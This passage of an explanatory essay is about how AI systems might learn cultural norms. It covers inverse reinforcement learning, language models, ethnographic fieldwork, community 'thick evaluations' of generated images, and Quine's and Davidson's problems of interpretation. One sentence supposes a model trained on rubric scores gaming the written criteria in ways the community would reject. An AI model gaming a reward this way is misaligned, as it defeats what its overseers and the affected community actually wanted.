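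The same model scored 74.1% on plot ideas from a 1920s handbook for writers. The other published scores imply that about three quarters of these plots had the same label, so giving that label every time would have scored about as well. After some additional training on the plots, the model reached 83.8%.

The comic was convenient because its two characters supply the labels, but those labels taught the model only verdicts. It could classify Goofus's behavior as wrong but couldn't identify why. Modern language models learn from far more text, including the arguments, apologies and advice columns in which people give their reasons. They therefore start with many accounts from people who hold the norms, whereas a classical IRL program starts with a designer's list of features.

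A language model can help when the designer's list of features is incomplete. An IRL program without "hard soles" among its features could never discover that the household is protecting a soft pine floor. A language model was probably trained on text about dented floors and could suggest the feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng et al., 2024) describes a method in which a language model proposes features that would explain what people did, IRL estimates each feature's weight, and the two steps alternate. In tests with simulated and real robots, this produced rewards that generalized well from a few demonstrations. But text about floors in general can't establish what this household thinks, so the learner still needs a contrast case or an answer from the hosts.

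The text also leaves out many people's accounts. About 93% of the words used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English. People who rarely write online are underrepresented in any language, and a model's only source for the Sikuani women's reasons for avoiding fish may be what researchers wrote. Data collected to correct such gaps can be skewed too. According to *PLURAL* (2026), the multi-country preference dataset PRISM leans heavily toward Western countries.

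Writers also leave out what they expect everyone to know. Frazier and colleagues chose a children's comic partly because writers of other stories usually assume readers already know the norms. Few men in Riyadh discussed women's work with their friends, so text from such a place might also contain little about what most men privately thought.

A model may also have learned an account but use it only when asked. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely gave traditional answers by default but could write them when told to vary the values. Traditional people would have to say whether they recognize these answers as their own, but in that test GPT-4o was the judge.

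### Living with the people who hold the norm

In participant observation, an anthropologist lives with a group, takes part in daily life and keeps detailed notes. Over a year or more, contrast cases come up without anyone staging them. The anthropologist hears what people say when someone breaks a rule, can ask about it the same day, and gets corrected after breaking one by accident.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali as an example. Two owners might bet large sums at even odds although one bird was visibly weaker. An inverse reinforcement learning program given only the bets might infer poor judgment or a love of risk. Geertz concluded that the money mattered less than loyalty and standing, and reported that men almost never bet against a relative's bird. A gambler who simply loved risk would have no reason to avoid such bets.

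But ethnographers can read too much into a practice. The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano objected in 1986 that Geertz attributed thoughts and feelings to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese person had them. By Harris's test, a thick description counts as emic only if the participants accept it.

Schmer-Galunder argues that AI developers wrongly assume that they can infer values from behavior, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a program should maximize those numbers. The paper's alternative is "thick alignment", the sociologist Alondra Nelson's term for approaches that study values in the context that gives them meaning. Schmer-Galunder considers one to three years of fieldwork impractical for this purpose and presents the paper as "not a roadmap but a reorientation", without a training procedure.

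Fieldwork could still help a designer choose the features for an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program. Schmer-Galunder mentions the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied gift exchange. People must return a gift, but returning it immediately would make the exchange a mere transaction. A standard IRL program discounts later rewards, so if its only relevant feature were "gift returned", it would plan to return every gift at once. A designer who had read Mauss would add the time since the gift. Adding that feature wouldn't answer Schmer-Galunder's more basic objection that some values don't survive being maximized. For example, someone who pursues a friendship for its usefulness no longer has a friendship.

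### Letting insiders judge

Developers can ask members of a community to judge what a model produces, instead of sending researchers to live among them. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues did this with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka for *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented on the resulting images, and discussed them in four-hour workshops.

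Many of the mistakes participants noticed involved norms. One image showed people boating at a gurudwara, a Sikh place of worship, which an Indian participant said nobody ever does. Another showed women wearing jewelry at a press club where, according to a Pakistani participant, women go to protest. An outsider could have checked whether the buildings looked right but probably wouldn't have noticed either problem.

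The participants sometimes couldn't explain what was wrong with an image, except to say "there's a vibe". They also disagreed. Some wanted images of Pakistan to include more women in Western clothes, to counter the stereotype that the country is backward, while others thought this would show only a small minority. Some participants changed their minds during the discussion, so the workshops didn't just record opinions people already had.

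Qadri and colleagues leave to future work how such judgments should shape a model. The simplest way would be to train a preference model on insiders' choices. The model would then learn insiders' preferences, but still only from their choices. Another way would be to write down insiders' criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) turns community members' criteria into scoring guides for an automated judge, and developers could use the scores as a reward. But anything insiders could only call a vibe would be lost, and a model trained on the scores might learn to satisfy the written criteria in ways the community would reject.

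Workshops are slow and don't scale easily, so developers might use them mainly to find out what larger tests should cover. For example, Oh and colleagues note that Korean emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. Tests based on English emails rarely check for this, and a developer who didn't know the custom wouldn't think to add a check.

### Isn't speech behavior too?

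Interviews, texts and workshops all consist of people speaking or writing, which is also behavior. One could therefore object that neither a program nor an anthropologist ever has evidence beyond behavior. If so, people's words may also fit several explanations.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known argument of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". If the phrase the linguist used for this meant "part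 of the same animal as" in the speaker's language, the speaker's answers would fit "rabbit part" too.

Quine concluded that translation is permanently underdetermined, since incompatible translations could fit everything a language's speakers would ever say, and no further fact would make one of them correct.

Donald Davidson, influenced by Quine, asked in the 1970s how anyone manages to interpret a stranger. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and the interpreter knows neither at first. Someone who says what seems to be the word for "rain" on a dry day may be mistaken, or the word may mean something else. Davidson argued that interpretation cannot begin without a principle of charity, which requires interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreters' own standards, and to choose translations accordingly.

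Armstrong and Mindermann's problem has the same structure, with a planner and a reward in place of beliefs and meanings. Charity serves the same purpose as their normative assumptions, and it carries the same risk when the people are unfamiliar. Harris was being charitable when he decided that the Brazilian children must prefer one shoe to two, because that preference made their behavior reasonable.

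Further conversation can correct such mistakes. A charitable scientist might take *ainawi*, the Sikuani word for certain spirits, as a figure of speech for toxins, because more of what the Sikuani say about fish would then be true. But the Sikuani also pray to the *ainawi* for protection, which makes little sense if the word means "toxins".

Quine's problem also matters less for norms than it may seem. A learner that translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" would still hunt and cook rabbits in the same way. But people who take off their shoes because of dirt and people who do so out of respect give different answers when asked about clean shoes.

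The objection is right that words need interpretation, but actions need it too, so this doesn't distinguish speech from other behavior. Schmer-Galunder writes that behavior is "always already interpreted". Even a data file entry such as "winked" or "took off shoes out of politeness" depends on someone's reading of a movement.

If speech counts as behavior, however, behavior can reveal much more about reasons. The two villages that explained the same custom differently, one by respect for the dead and the other by fear of disease, then behave differently because they say different things about it. Their behavior would be identical only if they also gave the same answers, made the same excuses and accepted the same arguments.

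Observed behavior can therefore show why people hold a norm only if it includes explanation and argument. The records used in IRL and preference modeling usually don't include them. Even in Community Alignment, raters explained fewer than half of their choices, and a standard preference model trained on the dataset would not use the explanations they gave.
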